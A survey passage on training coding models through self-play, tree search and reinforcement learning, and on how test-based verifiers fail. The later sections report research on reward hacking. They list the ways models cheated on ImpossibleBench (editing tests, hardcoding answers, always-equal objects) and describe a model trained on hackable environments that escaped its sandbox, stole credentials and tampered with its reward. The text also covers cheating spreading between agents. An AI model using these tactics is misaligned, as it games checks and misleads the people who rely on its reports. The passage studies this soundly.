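The model then switches to the repair role. It receives the broken repository and the tests it removed in the other role, which specify what the software should do. The researchers delete the project's history so the model can't look up the original code. If a repair fails, the resulting code can become a new bug for the model to fix.

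The system runs several checks before it accepts a bug. For example, each changed file must contribute to the problem, so restoring any one of them has to make at least one failing test pass. The model's reward for planting the bug then depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The reward is 0.775 for a bug that the model fixes once in eight attempts and 0.1 for one that it fixes four times. Extremely hard bugs are a poor choice because all eight attempts will probably fail. If p is the true chance that an attempt fixes the bug, the expected reward for a valid bug is 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26.

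Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The self-play model consistently scored higher than a version trained in the same repositories with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected.

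In further experiments, a model that was simply asked for bugs made trivial one-line changes and learned less from repairing them. Training on a fixed set of bugs from earlier self-play also worked less well than continuing to create new ones. But rewarding the model for bugs of suitable difficulty, rather than for any valid bug, made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate based on eight attempts is too noisy to teach the model what makes a bug hard.

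### Why the bug game can stall

More self-play made AlphaGo Zero stronger, but Wei and colleagues warn against too much of it in the bug game, because the role that plants bugs can earn a high reward without creating anything useful. It could add code that fails at random, with exactly the probability that maximizes its reward, and then make the repository too confusing for the other role to find the cause. Repairs would keep succeeding at the ideal rate without teaching the model anything.

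In a less extreme version, the proposer keeps making one kind of problem harder. If a model struggles to multiply long numbers, the proposer can add digits whenever the model improves, and never set any other kind of problem. Wei and colleagues recommend using many real repositories and keeping the bug-planting role close to its original instructions. They also doubt that self-play can teach a model to understand people's requests, since two copies of a model can communicate in ways that people wouldn't understand.

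*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later tested its own version of the method, with Qwen3-Coder and 101 starting issues, and found much smaller gains. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 28.2%, 28.6% and finally 29.1%. The total gain of 1.4 points is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations.

The two results are hard to compare because the models and repositories differed. Qwen3-Coder had already been trained extensively on software tasks, so it may already have made some of the easier improvements. Any reinforcement learning might have produced part of Wei and colleagues' larger gain.

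Liang and colleagues also identified a more specific cause. They examined four repair attempts at each of 63 planted bugs. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on three, so GRPO could learn only from the other 13 (21%).

They then used a stronger model as a teacher, which fixed 17 of the 47 hardest bugs at least once. In their full method, the student first imitates the teacher's successful repairs, then practises on bugs that it can fix some of the time. This raised its score to 31.7%, compared with 38.5% for the teacher. Adding the teacher's repairs to ordinary self-play gave 29.9%, so choosing suitable bugs also helped. But the method requires a stronger model, which developers at the frontier don't have.

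### Giving programs a winner

Another approach is to make programs compete. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had language models write programs to play games such as poker and tank combat. After each round, the models received records of the games and could revise their programs. This gives programming two of the features that helped in Go: a clear winner and an opponent that can keep improving. An improving opponent helps because an ordinary test is no longer useful for training once a program passes it.

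Yang and colleagues ran 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each, with eight models and six games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, winning 69.9% of its tournaments, but it won no rounds against an expert human-written program. They suggest using the tournaments for self-play training, but they did not train any models. The models they tested date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

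The tournaments show that feedback isn't enough to amplify a model that uses it badly. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 tested their changes in at least half of the rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall, but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. Part of that drop is probably because losses are more common against strong opponents, which are also likely to win the next round.

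Competition also rewards only the qualities that help a program win. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files in an average tournament, and never used 18 of them after the round in which it created them. The unused files didn't stop it from winning, but they would make real software harder to maintain.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, like the first AlphaGo, amplifies a model without distilling the result. A user provides a starting program and a scoring function. Gemini models then suggest changes based on earlier programs and their scores. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version and adds the promising ones to a database, which it uses to prompt the next round of suggestions.

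The loop improves the programs without changing the model's weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with methods that train the model on the problem it is trying to solve. *AgentDiscover* notes that people design the search procedure and the model only proposes candidates within it.

This has been enough to produce new results. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. The system was also tried on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google Cloud now offers the system to its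 customers.

AlphaEvolve doesn't need thousands of problems of suitable difficulty, because it can work on a single problem for as long as the score keeps improving. It can also use about 100 hours of computing time to evaluate one program, which would be impractical for most training runs. But working on one problem doesn't improve the underlying model for the next.

AlphaEvolve has indirectly helped to train later models by finding a faster way to divide up the matrix calculations used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%.

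## Why has tree search carried over poorly to language models, and is sampling a weaker substitute?

AlphaGo Zero chose among at most 362 moves per turn, in a game that lasts a few hundred turns. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and an answer can run to thousands of tokens. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang estimated that the full tree of Go games contains roughly 361³⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁶⁷, sequences of moves. For an answer of only 1,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible sequences.

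These totals exaggerate the difference, because a good policy rules out most of the tree in both cases. The harder problem is looking far enough ahead to tell whether a choice was good. If only two tokens are plausible at each step, a search with 1,600 simulations can cover every plausible continuation up to ten tokens ahead (1,024 sequences), which is about one short line of code. Ten moves of Go are often enough to settle a local fight, but one line of code rarely shows whether a program will work.

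Tree search is also more efficient in Go because players can reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order, which lets a program merge those branches. In text, two wordings of the same idea are different sequences of tokens, so a simple search has to evaluate both.

### Searching over larger steps

The usual remedy is to make each step larger, such as a line of code, a paragraph of reasoning, a command or a whole program. A 1,000-token answer might then have only 20 steps. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that larger steps shrink the tree but give less precise feedback and let the search guide the model less closely.

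Large steps also undermine the rule AlphaGo Zero uses to choose moves, which depends on returning to the same move many times. Jang points out that a language model will probably never produce the same paragraph twice. Visit counts were the training target in Go, but if the model writes 16 different paragraphs and the search visits each one once, the counts are all equal and don't show which paragraph is best. Jang also suspects that the rule would be too greedy for reasoning, favouring thoughts that are obviously correct but don't help to solve the problem.

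Tree search also requires an estimate of how likely an attempt is to succeed from each step. This is hard to judge, because half a program often can't run and a sound plan can still fail through a later mistake. One solution is to have the model finish the attempt several times from each step and count the successes. Suppose the true chances of success after two alternative lines of code are 30% and 40%. With eight completions of each, the standard error of the difference is about 24 percentage points, so the worse line will often have more successes. Reducing the error to five points for this one choice would take about 180 completions of each line.

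The other solution is to train a value model to evaluate unfinished work, as AlphaGo Zero's network does. But AlphaGo Zero's network only had to evaluate positions in one game, and it was trained on millions of finished games. A value model for reasoning has to evaluate partial solutions to problems that may have little in common.

### DeepSeek's attempt

DeepSeek tried this approach while developing its reasoning model R1. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the developers prompted the model to mark separate reasoning steps, then searched for answers using MCTS with a pre-trained value model. They trained both the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the process, as in AlphaGo Zero but with text in place of moves.

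The developers give two reasons why tree search didn't scale. The first is the size of the search space. They limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could leave the model stuck with solutions that were only better than their close neighbours. The second is that a value model guides every step of the search, and they found it hard to train one accurate enough for the model to keep improving. Search with a pre-trained value model could raise performance, so a single round of amplification could work, but repeated rounds of search and training remained "a significant challenge".

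DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check. Automatic labels could be unreliable, and human labelling was too slow to scale. The policy also learned to exploit the scoring model's flaws. Process reward models were good at ranking finished answers, but their benefit in training was too small to justify the extra computation. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi compared tree search guided by a process reward model with best-of-n, which samples n complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In a small test on 23 mathematics problems, they likewise found that tree search had no statistically significant advantage.

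DeepSeek presents these as its own early failures and says they don't show that the methods can't work. Jang similarly thinks "the jury is still out" and expects researchers to return to some form of forward search. Such search may suit mathematics better than a business negotiation, because mathematical reasoning has a more rigid structure that makes it clearer when to back up.

R1 instead learned mainly by reinforcement learning on complete attempts. Models trained this way do a kind of search within their own reasoning by trying an approach, detecting that it fails and going back to try another. One long attempt can therefore compare several ideas, which provides some of the benefit of a tree. But the verifier still gives only one result for the whole attempt.

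Learning from complete attempts also depends on what language models have already learned from human text. On the podcast, Patel gave the example of an untrained model completing the sentence "The sky is". If it learns only by guessing, it needs on the order of 100,000 guesses before it says "blue" and gets a reward. A single labelled example would have given it the answer.

### Where tree search has worked

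Tree search has done well on programs and proofs when a computer could check the finished result exactly and also provide reliable information before it was finished. DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) used AlphaZero's method to write short assembly programs, adding one basic processor instruction with each move. The system could run the unfinished program on sample inputs, so its network received the resulting contents of the processor's memory as well as the code. The reward depended on whether the program passed tests and how fast it ran.

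AlphaDev found a routine for sorting three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark, and reduced the routine for five numbers from 46 instructions to 42. Developers added its routines to a widely used C++ library. DeepMind reported that the new routines were up to 70% faster on short lists and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. The task suited the method unusually well, because the programs were short and a computer can test a three-number sorting routine on every possible ordering.

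AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, applied a similar method to proofs in the language Lean. Lean rejects an invalid step immediately, and after a valid step it displays the goals that remain. This gives the search an exact position to work from, as in a board game. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some of the solutions took up to three days.

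Microsoft's rStar-Math (2025) is closer to what DeepSeek attempted, because its models wrote solutions in ordinary language. Each step also included Python code, and the search discarded steps whose code didn't run. The researchers trained their step-scoring model on comparisons between steps instead of exact values, so the noisy estimates only had to be accurate enough to rank the steps. After four rounds, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH benchmark had risen from 58.8% to 90.0%. The higher score includes search at test time, and the first round relied on solutions from a much larger model. The result still shows that a loop based on tree search can run for several rounds on language, at least for small models and problems with known answers.

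Wei, Zhang and colleagues find that papers on MCTS methods routinely report gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline because it makes one attempt and always takes the most likely token. A fairer comparison would give ordinary sampling as much computation as the search.

### Tree search on whole programs

Ozerova and Trofimova (2025), in *TGPR*, avoided the problem of judging half-finished code by making every node a complete program. Each branch is a revision, and the search decides which program to revise next. For each program it draws a random number from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, and picks the program with the highest draw. The curve's two parameters are:

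α = 1 + C·R
β = 1 + C·(1 − R) + N

R is the program's score, N is the number of failed attempts to revise it, and C sets how much the score matters. If C is 10, a program with a score of 0.8 and no failed revisions has an average draw of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a program that scores 0.5. After five failed revisions, the first program's average falls to 0.53, so the search chooses the second almost as often. The search therefore spends less time on a high-scoring program as attempts to revise it fail.

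The tree only produced training data. The final model, based on Qwen-7B, didn't use the tree when answering. The table compares the results with ordinary GRPO.

| Benchmark | Pass@1: GRPO → with tree | Pass@10: GRPO → with tree |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 26.8% → 31.0% | 52.1% → 56.3% |
| HumanEval | 22.4% → 25.1% | 43.6% → 49.8% |
| APPS | 15.1% → 18.9% | 34.2% → 46.7% |

Pass@1 is the success rate with one attempt, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The largest gain, 12.5 points, was in pass@10 on APPS, which has the hardest problems of the three benchmarks. This suggests the tree helped the model find more kinds of solution. But the reward also measured how closely a program resembled a reference solution, which a developer wouldn't have for a new problem. The scores are also low, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a tree would help a strong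 coding model.

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used tree search only in board games, where it already works. They trained MuZero-like programs through self-play, ran 50 simulations at each chosen position, and turned the results into written explanations. Each explanation compares the preferred move with an alternative and may include the opponent's likely reply. The researchers replayed the moves to check that the explanations described them correctly, then trained language models on the explanations and on questions about the board, such as which moves were legal.

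The training included no mathematics, but it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6. Its win rate on games outside the training set rose from 15% to 45%. Base models often give badly formatted answers, so some of the improvement in mathematics may come from learning to answer questions properly. The improved language model also never guides the next search, so the loop is incomplete. The method does show that the results of tree search can help a language model even if the search never operates on text.

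### Does sampling only sharpen what the model can do?

To find out if learning from its own sampled attempts teaches a model anything new, researchers compare its pass@k before and after training. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the standard estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. For example, if 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

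Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 1% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is 92%. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen to 45%, while pass@256 has fallen to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

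| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, while pass@256 fell on both.

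This is a serious problem for the loop. If amplification means taking 256 attempts and keeping any that a verifier accepts, the amplified base model solves 69.1% of the test problems and the amplified trained model solves 63.9%. Training has improved the model on its own but weakened the amplified model that the next round would learn from. In AlphaGo Zero, training strengthened both the network alone and the network with search.

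The results on code were similar. Among the 50 or so LiveCodeBench problems for which Yue and colleagues list results, the starting model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not. In mathematics, a wrong argument can end in the right number, but a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. The researchers also read the starting model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved in one mathematics benchmark, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25.

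By contrast, a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation can therefore give a model abilities its base model lacked, if the teacher has them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model has no teacher beyond its own successful attempts.

Yue and colleagues argue that human text makes success likely enough for training to begin, but also keeps most of a model's attempts close to what it has already learned. Attempts that depart from it are usually nonsense, so training discourages them.

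### Where the lost solutions go

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) investigates how a model loses solutions during training, using the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, a player can make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. The game is small enough for a computer to list every solution.

Between steps 25 and 450 of a GRPO run, pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9%, while pass@256 fell from 75.0% to 62.1%. The share of all valid solutions that the model found fell from 46.7% to 26.8%. Most of the change was in which number and operation the model chose to start with.

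In a second run, which used an older algorithm called PPO, the researchers supplied a neglected opening, such as "4 ×", and let the model continue. This raised the rate at which it completed a solution of that kind from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same help earlier in training, the rate was 11.3%, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions even though it had almost stopped starting them on its own.

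The random noise in AlphaGo Zero's search gives it some protection against this. Standard GRPO has no equivalent, so an opening that does badly at first gets fewer chances to recover. But the loss is partly reversible. Blending some of the final model's layers with those from an earlier stage of training increased the share of solutions it found by 37% without reducing pass@1.

The PPO run also shows that the measured effect of training depends on the starting point. The original base model scored only 22.8% on pass@256, and fewer than 3% of its outputs were in a valid format. Pass@256 was up to 59.6% at step 50, then fell to 38.5% by step 275. Training first taught the model to give answers in a format the verifier could parse, then narrowed the range of answers it gave.

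### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Some critics of the sharpening view argue that the training runs were too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model overtake its base. Nvidia's ProRL project (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, and reported that it solved some that the starting model never did, however many attempts it made. Tree search may reduce the compute such training needs. *DeepSearch* (2025) used it during reinforcement learning and averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks with a model of the same size, using 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than extended training. That average alone doesn't show whether the model solved problems that the starting model couldn't.

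Another reply is that the training problems didn't suit the model, since GRPO can't learn from problems just beyond the model's ability because every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, then returned to GRPO.

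Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. So a model can learn to solve more problems with very little outside help. But the new methods came at least partly from the teacher, so the result is only weak evidence that a model can learn to solve more problems on its own.

New abilities might also come from combining old ones. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested models on questions such as the nationality of a film's director. A model must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so extra attempts don't help if each allows only one search. With 64 attempts and up to five searches in each, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved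 five that the base model didn't, and failed one that the base model solved.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's claim that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges" what the model can do. If training had no effect, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur by chance about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training didn't include, three became solvable and three stopped being solvable, which gives an idea of the normal variation. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model trained to copy expert searches for the same training questions solved only 73. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine that the imitation model couldn't, and failed on one that the imitation model solved.

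Studies of the models' internals have also produced differing results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features associated with reasoning that were absent early in reinforcement learning and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since one kind of representation may stay the same while others develop. Neither result establishes how many new problems a model can solve.

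The results from Yue and colleagues may also understate what reinforcement learning does for the largest models, because they tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning alone brought no meaningful improvement on competition mathematics in its early models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but large gains in models with 32 billion or more.

The distinction between sharpening and new ability also becomes less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task requires 20 correct decisions, and a model makes each one correctly half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so any practical test would count the task as beyond its ability. If training on shorter tasks raises its accuracy on each decision to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. The model could already make each decision correctly, but it can now finish a task it almost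 never finished before. This matters for software, where a single change can require dozens of commands and edits.

Go fits this description too. A network that plays at random has a tiny chance of playing a perfect game, so its pass@k would approach 100% with enough attempts. AlphaGo Zero's training also made moves that were already possible more likely, but it started from much smaller probabilities than language-model training usually can. Search made this possible by finding better moves before the network was likely to play them. Sampling is a weaker substitute because it finds a success only when the model already produces one, though a model that has learned from human text may do so within a few attempts.

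## Why is it harder to judge a program than to see who won a game?

Sampling many attempts helps only if something can pick out the successful ones. The rules of Go determine exactly who won a game, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

Suppose the tests for the function that converts "1h30m" into minutes cover "1h30m", "2h" and "45m". A correct function passes, but so does one that crashes on the space in "1h 30m", or one that stores those three answers in a table and returns zero for everything else.

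Users also care about more than correct output. The person who reported the bug may not have mentioned that the function should reject negative times, because every similar function in the library already does. An attacker might be able to freeze the server by submitting a string a million characters long. The function might be too slow for a large spreadsheet. Or the fix might copy 40 lines from another file, which works but leaves the next programmer with two copies to keep consistent.

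Engineers can write tests for some of this, such as whether a program meets a time limit or resists a list of known attacks. Readability is harder to test, because no short program can decide whether another programmer will understand the code. Whether the code will be easy to change is harder still to test, because the evidence appears only when somebody tries to change it, perhaps months after training ends. Go doesn't have this problem, because a win counts the same however it was achieved.

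### How errors in the tests build up

Suppose that a fraction p of a model's attempts are correct. The tests accept all of these, but they also accept a fraction f of the wrong attempts, called the false-positive rate. The share of accepted attempts that are wrong is then:

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

If 10% of 1,000 attempts are correct and the tests accept 5% of the wrong ones, they accept 100 correct attempts and 45 wrong ones, so about 31% of the accepted attempts are wrong. If only 1% are correct, the tests accept 10 correct attempts and about 50 wrong ones, and the share of accepted attempts that are wrong rises to about 83%.

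| Correct attempts | Accepted attempts that are wrong, if f is 5% | Value of f that would keep this share at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 31% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 83% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.011% |

The training data therefore get worse as tasks get harder. Sampling more attempts doesn't help, because it adds right and wrong ones in the same proportion. On hard tasks, if the model's success rate falls tenfold, the tests must let through about a tenth as many wrong attempts to keep the same share of correct ones in the data.

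The errors carry over into the next round. Suppose the new model learns to reproduce the 145 accepted attempts from the first example. All its attempts at that task now pass the tests, but only 69% are correct. Running the same tests again can't remove the wrong ones, and neither can GRPO, because every attempt earns the same reward.

In self-play, a stronger opponent can eventually punish such errors, but a fixed test suite doesn't get stricter as the model improves.

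Wilson and colleagues found that random errors mostly cancel out in training. A gap in a test suite causes systematic errors, because the suite rewards every attempt with a fault it doesn't check for. These errors are therefore more likely to affect other tasks.

### How often are the tests wrong?

Human reviewers checked SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software issues, to remove bad tasks, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that only 5–10% of its tasks were flawed. But OpenAI found design faults and contamination (models had already seen some of the material in training) and concluded that the benchmark no longer meaningfully measured progress. It recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro instead, and later audited that benchmark as well.

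OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and reading the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall, and it has withdrawn its recommendation.

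Some tests were too strict and rejected working solutions over details the task never specified. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. In other cases, the instructions omitted a requirement the hidden tests enforced, or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour.

These faults arise because people take the benchmarks' tasks and tests from the history of real projects. A programmer wrote those tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, so the tests didn't need to accept every other valid way of making it. Training sets collected from project histories are likely to have the same faults.

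The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model that scored 80.3% passed at least a third of the broken ones. An incomplete fix was enough to pass some of these, but for others the model would have had to guess an unstated detail or remember the original solution.

Strict tests harm training in a different way, by penalizing correct work. If a correct attempt fails because it names a function differently than the tests expect, GRPO makes that attempt less likely, along with the sound reasoning that led to it.

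### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Maintainers of an open-source project review each proposed change, called a pull request, and decide whether to merge it into the code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared passing tests with meeting the maintainers' standard for merging. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 issues from two large projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests used to grade its work.

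The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 pull requests that METR's staff reviewed by hand was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other faults such as hard-to-read code. One didn't correctly do what the issue asked. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four, about a third of the time a human had taken to do the whole task.

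That study was small, and METR's own staff made the judgements. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 pull requests by five AI models, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%.

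Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests. The models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. Many rejections were for style or other aspects of code quality, but some of the code broke other parts of the project or failed to fix the reported problem.

By the earlier arithmetic, this means that about half of the accepted attempts are wrong, in the sense of being unfit to merge. The tasks were fairly easy, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average.

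METR doesn't treat the gap as a permanent limit. The models had one try and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises code after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so AI developers can evidently improve qualities that the tests don't measure. METR also found that test scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but the evidence is weak because the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

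### Tests that only a cheat can pass

In these studies, most of the wrong attempts that passed were probably mistakes rather than reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the task. Reward hacking is hard to measure on ordinary benchmarks because they record both a hack and a correct solution as a pass.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat by giving them tests that contradict the instructions. In one task, a function should count certain integers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the researchers changed the test to expect 3. They told the models to follow the written instructions when the two conflicted and not to edit the tests. A model that obeys can't pass, so the pass rate is the rate of cheating.

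GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when a single expected value was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it cheated on only 2.9%. The models used several methods:

- They edited the tests, despite the instruction not to.
- They wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer.
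- They returned an object that counted as equal to anything the test compared it with.
- They kept a count of calls to the function, so that it could give different answers to the same question.

On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions but only 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. On the SWE-bench tasks, similar changes only reduced its rate from 66% to 54%. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All these models date from 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to current models, but the method still works for any model.

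### Why the loop reinforces cheating

Distillation reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. If a model makes attempt y with probability π(y), and the verifier gives it a reward r(y) of 1 or 0, a model trained to match the accepted attempts will make it with probability:

π′(y) = π(y) r(y) / Σ π(y) r(y)

The formula contains no term for how an attempt earned its reward. Suppose a model attempts to fix a hard bug 1,000 times. It fixes the bug once and overwrites the failing test nine times. All ten of those attempts pass, so the distilled model overwrites the test 90% of the time. Before training, a reviewer who looked at 50 attempts would probably have found no cheating.

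Cheating can also be useful on more tasks than a real solution, because the fix for one bug works only on that bug, while overwriting tests earns a reward wherever the test files are exposed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very rare at the start, if the training tasks are diverse enough.

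The evidence from trained models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then measured which it followed. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. That test found no such effect. The two models had different training, so the effect may depend on the tasks or on how much reinforcement learning a model receives.

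### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

The damage from a model learning to cheat on coding tests may go beyond bad code. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues of such cheating in production coding environments, the kind of training tasks a company uses for the models it releases. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites it among several studies in which cheating learned on some tasks spread to unrelated ones. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) also found that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games without any instruction to do so.

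In a larger follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They regard this as a plausible stand-in for a training run whose developers made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

The model learned to hack its training environments. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it then broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside computers to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack, which suggests that the hackable tasks caused the change.

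The misbehaviour was closely tied to scoring. In tests with no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, the model seemed aligned, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. The problem is therefore narrower, but also harder to detect, because ordinary alignment tests showed little wrong.

Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to recent incidents in which AI agents carried out unauthorised attacks. But when Anthropic assessed such incidents, it couldn't identify a single root cause, and it said that its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The experiment shows that a large amount of rewarded cheating can produce this behaviour, but not how much cheating was rewarded in the training of any released model.

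### Cheating that spreads between agents

Cheating can spread between agents without any training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems with one faulty test that only a forbidden cheat could pass. Working alone, agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

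The "accepted" label seems to act partly as permission. Single agents who were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted cheated in 30 of 68 cases without seeing an example, compared with 4 of 68 without that message. But agents also learn how to cheat from the record, even if the cheat is rejected. When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record.

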